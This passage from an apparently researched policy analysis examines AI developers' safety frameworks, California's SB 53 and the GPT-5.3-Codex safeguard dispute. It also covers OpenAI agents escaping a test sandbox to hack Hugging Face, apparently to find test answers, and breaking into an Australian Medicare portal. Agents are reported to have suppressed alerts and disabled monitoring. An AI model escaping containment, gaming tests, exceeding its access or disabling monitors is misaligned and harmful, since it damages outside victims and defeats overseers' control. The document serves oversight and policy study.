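OpenAI's reading has some support. The framework calls its safeguards "risk-specific", and the only misalignment risk in the cyber row involves long-range autonomy. If the model lacks that ability, the risk may not exist, and a safeguard against it would have little purpose. The passage on long-range autonomy may also mean that a misalignment report is necessary only when a model has both cyber capability and long-range autonomy.

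But the Midas Project's reading fits the text better. The requirement does not mention autonomy, though it does include another condition, large-scale internal use, and the requirement next to it applies only to external deployment. OpenAI evidently wrote conditions into this column when it wanted them, so it would probably have written an autonomy condition there too if it had intended one.

The last passage in the table treats a lack of autonomy as one way to show that a model is safe enough. This also suggests that OpenAI should have made this argument in a Safeguards Report instead of treating the requirement as irrelevant. The practical difference may be small, since an OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the company's Safety Advisory Group had confirmed the judgement on autonomy.

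Independent readers mostly agreed with the Midas Project. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The outside review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* gave the same reading in April 2025, before the model existed and when its author had no reason to take sides. It listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a High cyber rating, but qualified this slightly with the word "probably".

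### Whether the model had long-range autonomy

Even on OpenAI's reading, the safeguards were unnecessary only if GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for this and no settled threshold. It relied on its experts' judgement and on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which measures how well models complete tasks on a computer's command line.

Some of the evidence supports OpenAI. Irregular, an outside security company, tested the model on multi-stage attack scenarios with realistic constraints, and the model solved none of them. In OpenAI's own simulated networks, it solved 12 of 15 scenarios but failed two that tested its ability to evade defences or hijack trusted infrastructure.

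Other results are harder to reconcile with the company's position. OpenAI's system card describes the model's performance in those networks as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model kept making progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. The Midas Project pointed out that an older, less capable OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

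The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, accused OpenAI of inconsistency because it treated the model as High in cyber capability when it could not rule this out, but did not take the same precaution with autonomy. This is a good objection, but it doesn't by itself establish a breach. The framework leaves such decisions to "holistic judgment" and has no general rule requiring OpenAI to assume a model has any ability it cannot measure.

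A company in this position also has a reason to conclude that its model lacks the ability. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's framework, said the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked relevant capabilities. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. There is no direct evidence that it led OpenAI to do so either, but OpenAI had already built the model and wanted to sell it.

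On balance, OpenAI probably broke its framework as written. It is less certain that it broke the law.

### What happened after the complaint

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing California's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. By early December, no investigation or penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex had become public. California sued OpenAI in November over a separate matter, an attack by OpenAI's agents on another company in July.

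The law gives the Attorney General at least three possible arguments:

- **OpenAI failed to follow its framework.** This is the most direct claim. SB 53 has a good-faith exception for misleading statements, but not for failing to comply with a framework, so an honest misunderstanding would not necessarily protect OpenAI.
- **OpenAI made a misleading statement.** Its system card says near the beginning that the High rating was "activating the associated safeguards". This claim is weaker, because OpenAI disclosed the gap later in the same document and could argue that it acted in good faith.
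- **OpenAI changed its framework without following the rules for changes.** If the new condition was a material modification, the company had until 7 March to publish a modified framework and a justification. OpenAI called the condition a clarification of what it had always meant, so a court would first have to reject that description.

All three are harder to argue because it is unclear which document the law applied to. Nolan's report treats the Preparedness Framework as legally binding, but on 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document for legal purposes (announced in OpenAI, 2026). The announcement does not identify the document that served this purpose in February.

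OpenAI identifies its new *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53. The document's middle level of cyber risk closely matches the old definition of High, but the disputed rule is absent. Instead, OpenAI promises "appropriate safety mitigations" and says it will not deploy a model if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level. The framework's levels for loss of control are mostly "exploratory".

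OpenAI had a legitimate reason to write a separate document. The Preparedness Framework covers harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, whereas SB 53 starts at 50 people or $1 billion. The European Union's code of practice also has its own requirements. But these differences did not require OpenAI to leave out its more specific safeguards. If a similar dispute arose today, the Attorney General would have to show that OpenAI's safeguards were not "appropriate", which is much harder than showing that a listed safeguard was missing.

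The Preparedness Framework still has some legal effect. OpenAI says the two documents together describe its practices, and SB 53 forbids a developer from making materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, wherever those statements appear. Falsely claiming to have followed the Preparedness Framework could therefore break the law, even if failing to follow it no longer does.

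Anthropic had already made a similar split. According to Gallagher, the company published a separate compliance document just before SB 53 took effect, which included risk levels but attached no binding safeguards to them. Its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which campaigns for stricter rules, but OpenAI's later document follows the same pattern.

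OpenAI had also promised to state its intended meaning more explicitly in future versions of the Preparedness Framework. Six months later it was still preparing the next version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). By then the same safeguard was in question again because, after the July incident, some experts doubted that OpenAI had properly implemented it, as Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) reports.

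### Enforcing a standard the company wrote

When Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet argued that its own controls were good enough, auditors could compare them with a rule the department had not written. In California, the company accused of breaking the rule also wrote it, so outsiders have no easy way to check what the company says it meant.

Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract clause against the party that wrote it, since that party could have been clearer. SB 53 has no such rule for safety frameworks. Courts must interpret the act itself "liberally" to achieve its purposes, which might help the Attorney General, but a court could decide that this requirement doesn't extend to a company's own framework.

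The law may encourage companies to write vague frameworks. Mowshowitz supports holding OpenAI to its framework, but he notes that a penalty would punish the company for making a good commitment and being honest about not meeting it. A competitor with a vaguer framework could have released the same model without facing an accusation. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible violation embarrassing because the law lets a company choose its plan and change it as needed.

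More precise wording helps, but a company can still dispute when it applies. A week after publishing its 50 per cent limit on lying in August 2025, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time, according to Gallagher, and argued that the limit did not cover coding models. SB 53 was not yet in force. Outsiders could at least see the problem easily from the number, whereas the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is about how to read a table.

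Google's framework shows the difficulty with words such as "material". In it, Google promises new evaluations after a material increase in a model's performance. In February 2026 Google updated its Deep Think system, which scored 84.6 per cent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google first said that the older model's evaluations applied, and later that it had done additional ones. Google may well have tested the system properly, but outsiders could not tell from its answers.

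Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, defends leaving the details to companies, arguing that the technology changes too quickly for lawmakers to define the best standards. Gallagher points to a third option, used in US financial accounting, where an independent board of experts writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. A board for AI safety would have less established practice to draw on because the field is much younger, but it could at least settle disputes over wording before a model is released.

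California could also require companies to write more detailed frameworks. Singer and colleagues list the level of detail among the choices the state still faces in implementing the law. If it required companies to name the safeguards they will apply at each threshold, OpenAI could not satisfy the law with a general promise of appropriate measures.

### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It said the state should amend the law "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The July attack had exposed a gap in SB 53, which did not cover it (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Calvin told Mission Local that SB 1047, the bill Newsom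 vetoed, would have let the state start work on mandatory audits.

When a dominant company asks for stricter regulation, people may suspect that it wants to burden its competitors. OpenAI already has safety staff, lawyers and testing systems, so new requirements might cost it less, relative to its size, than a smaller rival. SB 53 limits this effect because its most demanding duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Unless the state lowered that threshold, the extra burden would fall mainly on OpenAI and other large developers, especially those with less detailed safety frameworks.

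The request also came less than three months after OpenAI had chosen a general document as its legally binding framework. OpenAI could have added the Preparedness Framework's specific safeguards to that document at any time without an amendment to the law, and the Attorney General could then have enforced them. A company might reasonably hesitate to accept legal risks that its competitors avoid, and that is a good argument for a common rule. Lawmakers can test how serious OpenAI is by asking whether it would support a requirement to name specific safeguards, with an outside assessor to decide whether they are in place.

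## OpenAI's 2026 agent incidents and the official responses

In mid-2026, AI agents that OpenAI was developing broke into other organisations' computer systems. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. The victims included Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and data, and Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

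The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex concerned a safeguard that OpenAI had left out, with no known harm as a result. These later cases affected outsiders, so they provide evidence of how well a developer's controls work in practice and what governments do when those controls fail.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, because the filters would have hidden what the models could do. It relied instead on a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep models off the open internet, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

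With the filters off, the sandbox was in effect a compensating control. It had to protect outsiders as well as the filters would have, and it failed. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the state's later complaint, about 700 agents were involved and the attack lasted roughly two and a half days. The agents accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face found no effect on its customers' other models, datasets or applications.

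The remaining safeguard, monitoring, also failed to alert OpenAI in time. Hugging Face detected the attack and stopped it on its own, days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own test. Hugging Face described the break-in publicly on 16 July. OpenAI announced its part in it on 21 July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

### The Medicare statistics portal

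On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency, but nobody knew it yet. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from emails and text messages. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was researching medical spending. It had failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare before it broke into the portal, where it retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient-level records or personal information, deleted data or kept its access.

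OpenAI found the breach by reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August but did not email Services Australia until 10 September, when it used an address meant for security tips from the public. Agency staff saw the message the next afternoon, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

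| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI had documented it | Up to 54 |
| From then until OpenAI emailed Services Australia | At least 29 |
| From the email until the Prime Minister's office knew | 9 |

OpenAI was responsible for 83 of these 92 days, and most of them probably passed before its security team knew it had anything to report. A prompt email would have shortened the delay by about a month, and monitoring that caught the agent in June would have shortened it by nearly three. Catching it then would also have warned OpenAI, before its agents attacked Hugging Face, that they could break into other organisations' systems. In October, METR reported that OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents still had gaps when outside researchers tested it over the summer.

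The government's nine-day delay is easier to defend, because an agency has to check whether a tip is real before alarming ministers. But the government confirmed the flaw four days before the news reached the Prime Minister's office. The public knows these dates only because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the documents, which the government released on 23 November. The documents also show that staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready.

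### California's complaint

American states began questioning OpenAI within weeks of the Hugging Face attack. In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Alabama, a member of the coalition, then issued a subpoena for information (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California served its own subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

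California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* contains allegations that no court has yet tested. The main ones are:

- **OpenAI broke its own rules.** The state alleges that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain its models.
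- **It misled the public.** OpenAI had said that it tested its models in secure environments, under strict control and constant oversight. The state alleges that these assurances were misleading.
- **It missed or ignored warnings.** In the weeks before the July attack, according to the complaint, there were signs that agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other people's systems.
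- **It obstructed the investigation.** The state says that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

The attack was "entirely foreseeable", according to the complaint. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, gave this claim some support by telling KQED that such behaviour had been a focus of their work at the company. But Herbert-Voss also called it a really difficult problem to defend against. A company that foresees a danger but doesn't know how to prevent it can still postpone the test.

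According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If both counts use the same definition, OpenAI had disclosed at most about a third of the incidents. The larger count may be incomplete, since the state alleges that OpenAI withheld details.

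Some of the other incidents may have been minor. If an agent leaves its sandbox and does nothing else, there is no outside victim to warn, and publishing every case could make the serious ones harder to notice. But OpenAI chose which incidents to make public, so outsiders cannot check whether it left out only the minor ones.

### Why the state used older laws

The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, summarises the grounds under the Unfair Competition Law as creating a public nuisance, deceiving people and acting unfairly. None of these is a breach of SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law also bans "unlawful" business practices, which could let the state bring in violations of other statutes, but these accounts do not suggest that it has done so with SB 53.

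SB 53 would have been a weak basis for this lawsuit. It did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, and by July OpenAI's legally binding framework was too general to enforce easily.

The older laws depend less on what OpenAI wrote. To prove a public nuisance, the state has to show interference with rights shared by a community or a large number of people, so even a developer with no safety framework could lose such a case. A deception claim does depend on the company's promises, but it covers public assurances as well as the formal framework, and the state does not have to show a risk of catastrophe on the scale SB 53 requires.

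The disadvantage is that a court will have to decide whether an AI test that went wrong counts as an unfair business practice or a public nuisance, whereas SB 53 was written for AI developers. The decision may take years, and in the meantime other developers cannot learn from a vague law exactly which precautions they need.

The fines are also small. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The total could be much higher if the court instead counted, for instance, each person a statement misled.

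The state's other demands matter more to a company of OpenAI's size. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. A court order could also require specific safeguards, which SB 53 does not do.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem and had dealt constructively with the Attorney General's office. The state's account of OpenAI's cooperation is almost the opposite, and the public cannot judge between the two accounts without the correspondence, which it does not have.

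Other companies appear to have the same problem. Four days before California sued, four advocacy groups filed a case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) refers to reports that several developers were investigating first dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of attacks and similar losses of control. Two of its examples involve Anthropic's models: a false tip to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder, and access to Georgia's paywalled vote count data.

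OpenAI is therefore right that the problem is not unique to it, which makes it harder to blame everything on a careless culture at one company, as California does. But a shared problem does not rebut the more specific claims that OpenAI broke its own policies and misled the public about its tests. If other developers did the same, the state would have grounds to sue them too.

OpenAI says it has since strengthened its safeguards. According to Xinhua, OpenAI is setting up more isolated test environments, tightening restrictions on internet access and adding monitoring. Boone reports that OpenAI has also published technical and independent reports and created a framework for identifying when agents act against the company's instructions or goals.

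These changes address the right problems, since both isolation and monitoring failed in July, and they came quickly by the standards of government security programmes. However, Bonta noted that in early October, after these efforts had begun, OpenAI reported that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI deserves credit for reporting this, but it means that besides installing more monitoring, someone has to test whether it still works when an agent interferes with it.

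### Australia's rapid review

Australia responded with a review led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C). PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* described OpenAI as constructive once it had contacted Services Australia, but judged the timing and method of that first contact "inadequate". The review called for the government to demand major improvements in how AI companies report incidents, and to back safety rules with meaningful consequences.

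The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November. CNA headlined its report *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026), but the recommendation on reporting is only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time, including cyber incidents caused by agents and other misaligned behaviour. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review creates no new duty and sets no start date.

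The government can therefore carry out this recommendation in full without requiring any company to report anything. Information Age reports that the government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, which gives more reason to expect action than there was when agencies agreed "in principle" to verify security returns.

The Medicare case suggests that such a law would need to cover monitoring as well as reporting. If Australia had applied California's 15-day limit to this breach, and OpenAI had discovered it on 12 August, Services Australia would have heard by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. The limit would not have helped OpenAI notice the breach sooner. To address that delay, a law would have to require companies to monitor their agents and give someone the power to check that the monitoring works.

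A law should also specify whom to notify. OpenAI's choice of a public inbox caused a delay of about a day and a half, which mattered little in September but could matter a lot during an ongoing attack. A single government contact point would fix this at little expense.

The other recommendations, which rely more on cooperation, include exchanging staff with AI companies, working with OpenAI's Australian taskforce, and encouraging developers to set up research and safety work in Australia so that the government has more leverage over them. Officials need developers' help because developers know far more than governments about what their models can do. But a government seeking investment from AI companies may hesitate to penalise them, so encouraging them to set up in Australia could instead give them more leverage over the country.

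### What the review says about the government

The reviewers also criticised the government's own arrangements. They found that its procedures for cyber incidents work well for malicious attacks but were not designed to recognise an AI agent that breaks in without anyone telling it to. Officials were unsure how novel the incident was, so they were slow to consider what it meant beyond the affected portal. The reviewers call for technical agencies to share information faster with the National Cyber Security Coordinator.

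PM&C recommends that agencies reduce legacy technology, put fewer systems on the internet where possible, and continue moving data to secure central systems, all of which they already know they should do. It also wants more use of AI in cyber defence. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports that the government had ordered departments in September to urgently review the security of outdated systems.

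Home Affairs had given agencies similar advice in an earlier notice on frontier AI. According to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*, the department warned that AI was cutting the time attackers need from days to hours, and told agencies to implement the Essential Eight and fix other long-neglected basics. It said agencies did not need the most advanced AI models to stay protected.

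This advice is sensible, but repeating it does not give agencies the money or staff to replace old systems. AI agents do strengthen the case for funding that work. OpenAI's agent went to an obscure statistics portal because it was looking for statistics, so agencies can no longer assume that such sites are too uninteresting to attack.

In 2024, ANAO's *Management of cyber security incidents* had already concluded that Services Australia was not well placed to keep its services running or recover them after a significant incident. The agency's arrangements for managing incidents were "partly effective", according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024). The audit was about coping with a serious attack, and the Medicare breach was small, so the audit does not explain how the agent got in. The public also cannot check whether Services Australia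 met the Essential Eight, because its rating is secret.

### Comparing how incidents are reported

Government agencies do not report all their incidents either. Only 35 per cent of Australian entities reported at least half of their cyber security incidents to the Australian Signals Directorate, according to its annual survey. OpenAI publicly disclosed 27 of more than 80 losses of control, or at most 34 per cent. These percentages are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of entities and the second is a share of incidents.

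| | Australian entities | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What the percentage counts | Organisations that reported at least half of their incidents | Incidents |
| Who received the reports | The Australian Signals Directorate | The public |
| Usual role in the incident | Target | Developer of the agent responsible |
| Source of the figure | Entities' answers to a survey | California's complaint |

The Australian figure does not measure the share of incidents that entities reported. If every entity had the same number of incidents, the Directorate would have heard about 17.5 per cent of them if the 35 per cent reported exactly half of theirs and the rest reported none. It would have heard about nearly 67.5 per cent if the 35 per cent reported all of theirs and the rest reported just under half. The real share could fall outside this range because some entities have far more incidents than others.

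The audiences also differ. Telling a security agency in private is much less embarrassing than telling the public, so the Australian figure should be compared with what OpenAI told governments. OpenAI looks better in one respect by that comparison, because it acknowledged more than 80 incidents to California, but it did so after the state had begun investigating, and the state alleges that it is still withholding details. Nobody has published how many incidents OpenAI reported to a government without being asked.

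Developers also have more to lose than agencies by reporting an attack. An agency that reports one admits a weakness but may get help from the Directorate, while a developer that reports one may help a victim to sue it. Developers can also stay silent more easily. California requires companies to disclose data breaches they suffer, but KQED points out that there is no similar public disclosure rule for AI developers whose models escape during testing.

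Both figures also leave out incidents that nobody noticed. Services Australia could not have reported the Medicare breach in June, because it did not know about it. An agency that detected one attack out of 20 and reported it would have a 100% reporting rate, while one that detected all 20 and reported nine would fall below the Directorate's halfway mark.

AI developers that search for incidents can appear less safe than those that don't. OpenAI searched its old records and found incidents it had missed, which made its disclosure rate look worse and gave the state more to ask about. When KQED wrote about the Hugging Face attack in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that their models had escaped containment. The other developers may have had safer models, better sandboxes or fewer people looking for escapes. A law that requires companies to report the incidents they find,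 but not to search for them, would favour the companies that search least.

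## What the cases share, where they differ, and what they predict

Governments wrote the rules in the cyber security cases, and companies wrote most of them in the AI cases. In both groups, organisations tended to finish the plan but leave much of the work undone.

| Case | Who wrote the rule | Who checks | What failure costs | Where implementation broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's Essential Eight | The government | Mostly the agency itself | Very little | Installing the measures everywhere and maintaining them |
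| Britain's GovAssure | The government | The department, then an outside assessor for most of the systems it picked | A repair plan to agree | Money and staff for repairs |
| US security law (FISMA) | Congress and the executive | An inspector general or outside auditor | A poor rating | Consistent installation across the agency |
| US binding directives | The Department of Homeland Security | Scans and agencies' own reports | No fine | The difficult repairs |
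| US defence contractors | The government | Mostly the company itself | Lost contracts or a fraud settlement | Installing the measures and reporting the true score |
| Voluntary AI promises | The companies, with governments | Researchers and campaigners | Bad publicity | Vague wording, and frameworks that never appeared |
| GPT-5.3-Codex and SB 53 | California wrote the duty, OpenAI the safeguards | The state's Attorney General | Up to $1 million per violation | A safeguard missing at release |
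| OpenAI's agent incidents | OpenAI | Mostly OpenAI | A lawsuit | Containment and monitoring |

### What recurs

Organizations tend to finish plans first because a small team can write one without much help. Far more Australian bodies had a plan for cyber incidents than had the average Essential Eight measure in place. Nearly all the American agencies that GAO checked had zero trust plans, but few had addressed all the guidance. Most Seoul signatories published a safety framework, but most of those frameworks scored zero on internal audit.

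A written plan is still worth having because it gives outsiders something to check. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of leaving out a safeguard only because OpenAI had put that safeguard in its framework.

Self-reports seem least reliable where an organisation has to judge whether something is good enough. Australian auditors upheld most claims that a measure was fully in place, but rejected all seven of the Department of Parliamentary Services' claims to be managing the risk by other means. One department is weak evidence about others, but AI safety frameworks consist largely of similar judgements, such as OpenAI's view that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy.

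Organizations fall behind on the expensive measures. US agencies fixed most critical flaws on time, but fixed few of the major weaknesses in their most important systems. Of the commitments AI companies made to the White House in 2023, they scored lowest on protecting model weights, which is expensive and invisible to customers.

Auditors also repeat the same findings when those findings have no consequences, as Australia's did in 2018 and again in the 2020–21 audit. American agencies did much of what the directives required without fines, and Australian email protection improved after department heads had to explain their scan results to ASD. Having to explain a bad result seems to have some of the effect of a penalty, at least when the problem is easy to fix, but none of the cases shows it working for a problem that is hard to fix.

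### Why the record should carry over

Competition for money and time is one of several causes of these failures that agencies and AI developers share. Some British departments cut their cyber programmes to pay for other priorities. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* summarises New York Times reporting that staff concerns about cyber security went unheeded at OpenAI months before the Hugging Face attack. In company emails seen by the newspaper, executives called for faster model testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. In both cases, managers chose something they could deliver soon over protection against an event that might never happen.

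Self-assessment is another shared cause. Australian agencies rate their own compliance with the government's standard, and AI developers rate their own compliance with standards they wrote themselves. Penalties are also weak in both cases. An agency with a poor rating keeps operating, and SB 53's maximum fine for one violation is tiny compared with OpenAI's value.

Defence contractors are the closest comparison to AI companies because they are private companies that chose to accept the rule and could lose money by breaking it. All ten research contractors in the Pentagon's 2022 audit still fell short, so ordinary commercial incentives evidently aren't enough by themselves to ensure compliance.

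### Why it might not

Frontier developers are few and rich. Six companies have signed the newest American safety agreement, whereas about 80,000 defence contractors need certification. A shortage of assessors that would cripple the larger programme need not matter for six companies, since a government could put a team in each. British departments struggled to hire security staff on civil service pay, but AI developers can outbid almost anyone for the same people.

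AI developers also don't have payments systems from the 1990s. Without legacy systems, the Australian failure rate in 2025 might have been as low as 19 per cent, if every body that blamed them would otherwise have complied, or as high as the actual 78 per cent, if none would have. The range is wide, but it suggests that 78 per cent is too high a forecast for a company installing the same eight measures on new equipment.

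Outsiders also watch developers more closely. Campaigners can compare each model's safety report with the company's framework, but nobody outside the Australian government can do the same for an agency, because ASD does not name the weak ones. Developers have to worry about courts and investors as well. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack, and that Anthropic warned in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots.

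However, this scrutiny works better on documents than on systems. Services Australia did not know that an OpenAI agent had broken into its Medicare portal until OpenAI sent an email.

### What makes the developers' task harder

Competition is one reason to expect AI safety commitments to fail more often than security baselines. A tax office can postpone a new website to install MFA without losing taxpayers to a rival, but an AI developer that delays a model may fall behind its competitors. Under its current policy, Anthropic promises to delay a dangerous model only while it believes it has a significant lead.

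Developers can also close a gap by rewriting their own promises, which agencies usually cannot do.

The largest difference may be in the safeguards themselves. A software patch normally removes a known flaw, and a tester can confirm that the flaw is gone. Anthropic found that tests often could not establish whether an AI model had crossed a danger threshold. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

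Unlike patches, AI safeguards can also fail because the system they control interferes with them. OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A control on such a system can therefore pass its test in March and fail in April even if staff have changed nothing.

On balance, the cyber security record is a better guide to the order in which AI developers will carry out their safety commitments than to how many developers will fail to do so. The order depends mostly on which tasks are cheap, quick and visible, and this applies to both companies and agencies. The failure rate depends on budgets, old systems and the counting method, which all differ between companies and agencies. With only six companies, one company's decision also changes the rate by 17 percentage points.

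### Limits of the evidence

Auditors don't pick organisations at random. If they favour agencies they already suspect, their results will exaggerate the problem. This is less of a concern for ANAO's 2020–21 audit, which included agencies that had rated themselves high and agencies that had rated themselves low. The British results probably understate the problem, since departments chose which systems to submit.

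The AI evidence has its own bias, towards developers that disclose more. OpenAI appears in so much of it partly because it published more. It disclosed the missing safeguard in its own report and found the Medicare breach in its own search of old records. A developer with the same habits that disclosed less would have left much less evidence. California's allegations against OpenAI also remain untested in court.

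Compliance with a requirement is an imperfect measure of security. Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet failed on administrator privileges with little sign of harm, while Advanced, the British health software supplier, had MFA almost everywhere and still lost patient data. Compliance rates do not count break-ins, so they cannot establish how much harm the implementation gap caused. Likewise, Anthropic's three-day delay in finishing its safety tests probably endangered nobody, whereas another AI company could keep every promise in a vague framework and still release a dangerous model.

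### The White House Accord

A new agreement will soon provide better evidence. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). The White House now lists xAI under its parent company, SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which joined the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

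The Accord is two pages long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers that each company should set up:

1. controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use, and that keep it from hacking other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems it finds;
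3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator, who also assesses whether the controls work;
4. an independent committee of the board, which receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This fills a gap left by earlier commitments. The 2023 commitments had no system for monitoring compliance, and the Seoul text let companies decide whether outsiders would take part. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute considers the Accord a positive step in many ways, though he thinks it leaves other questions open.

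The last step, a consequence for failure, is still missing. According to Duball, the White House announced no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called the agreement "morally binding". The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the administration's AI task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". It is unclear what the task force would do about such a failure.

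The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force met the companies. According to the White House statement quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, each company will form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

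A company has 28 days to hire an auditor, who may then arrive a month before there are any minimum standards to audit against. The auditor could help write the standards in that time, but Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that an assessor's objectivity "deserves scrutiny" if it helped design a company's controls. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments, so she has an interest in strict rules on who may do them, but her point is sound.

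Companies choose their own auditors under the Accord. Desai notes that it does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. The Accord also does not specify what an auditor may see. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, argues that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A developer could hire an excellent auditor and show it only one product, much as most British departments submitted between one and three systems to GovAssure.

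The auditor's report goes to the board committee. Neither the four layers nor the December dates require the company to publish it or send it to the government.

Evaluators have proposed stricter terms. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls on developers to let outside groups work inside the company with full control over what those groups write. Under its terms, a developer should not own the evaluator, give it other significant business or make its payment depend on the findings. Evaluators should also disclose their methods, findings and level of access.

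Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the forum's separate guidelines on independence have gaps. For instance, the employment check misses an evaluator who recently worked for the developer or has a job offer from it. He also objects that the guidelines cannot stop a developer from using future access as leverage. An evaluator who writes a harsh report may worry about not being invited back.

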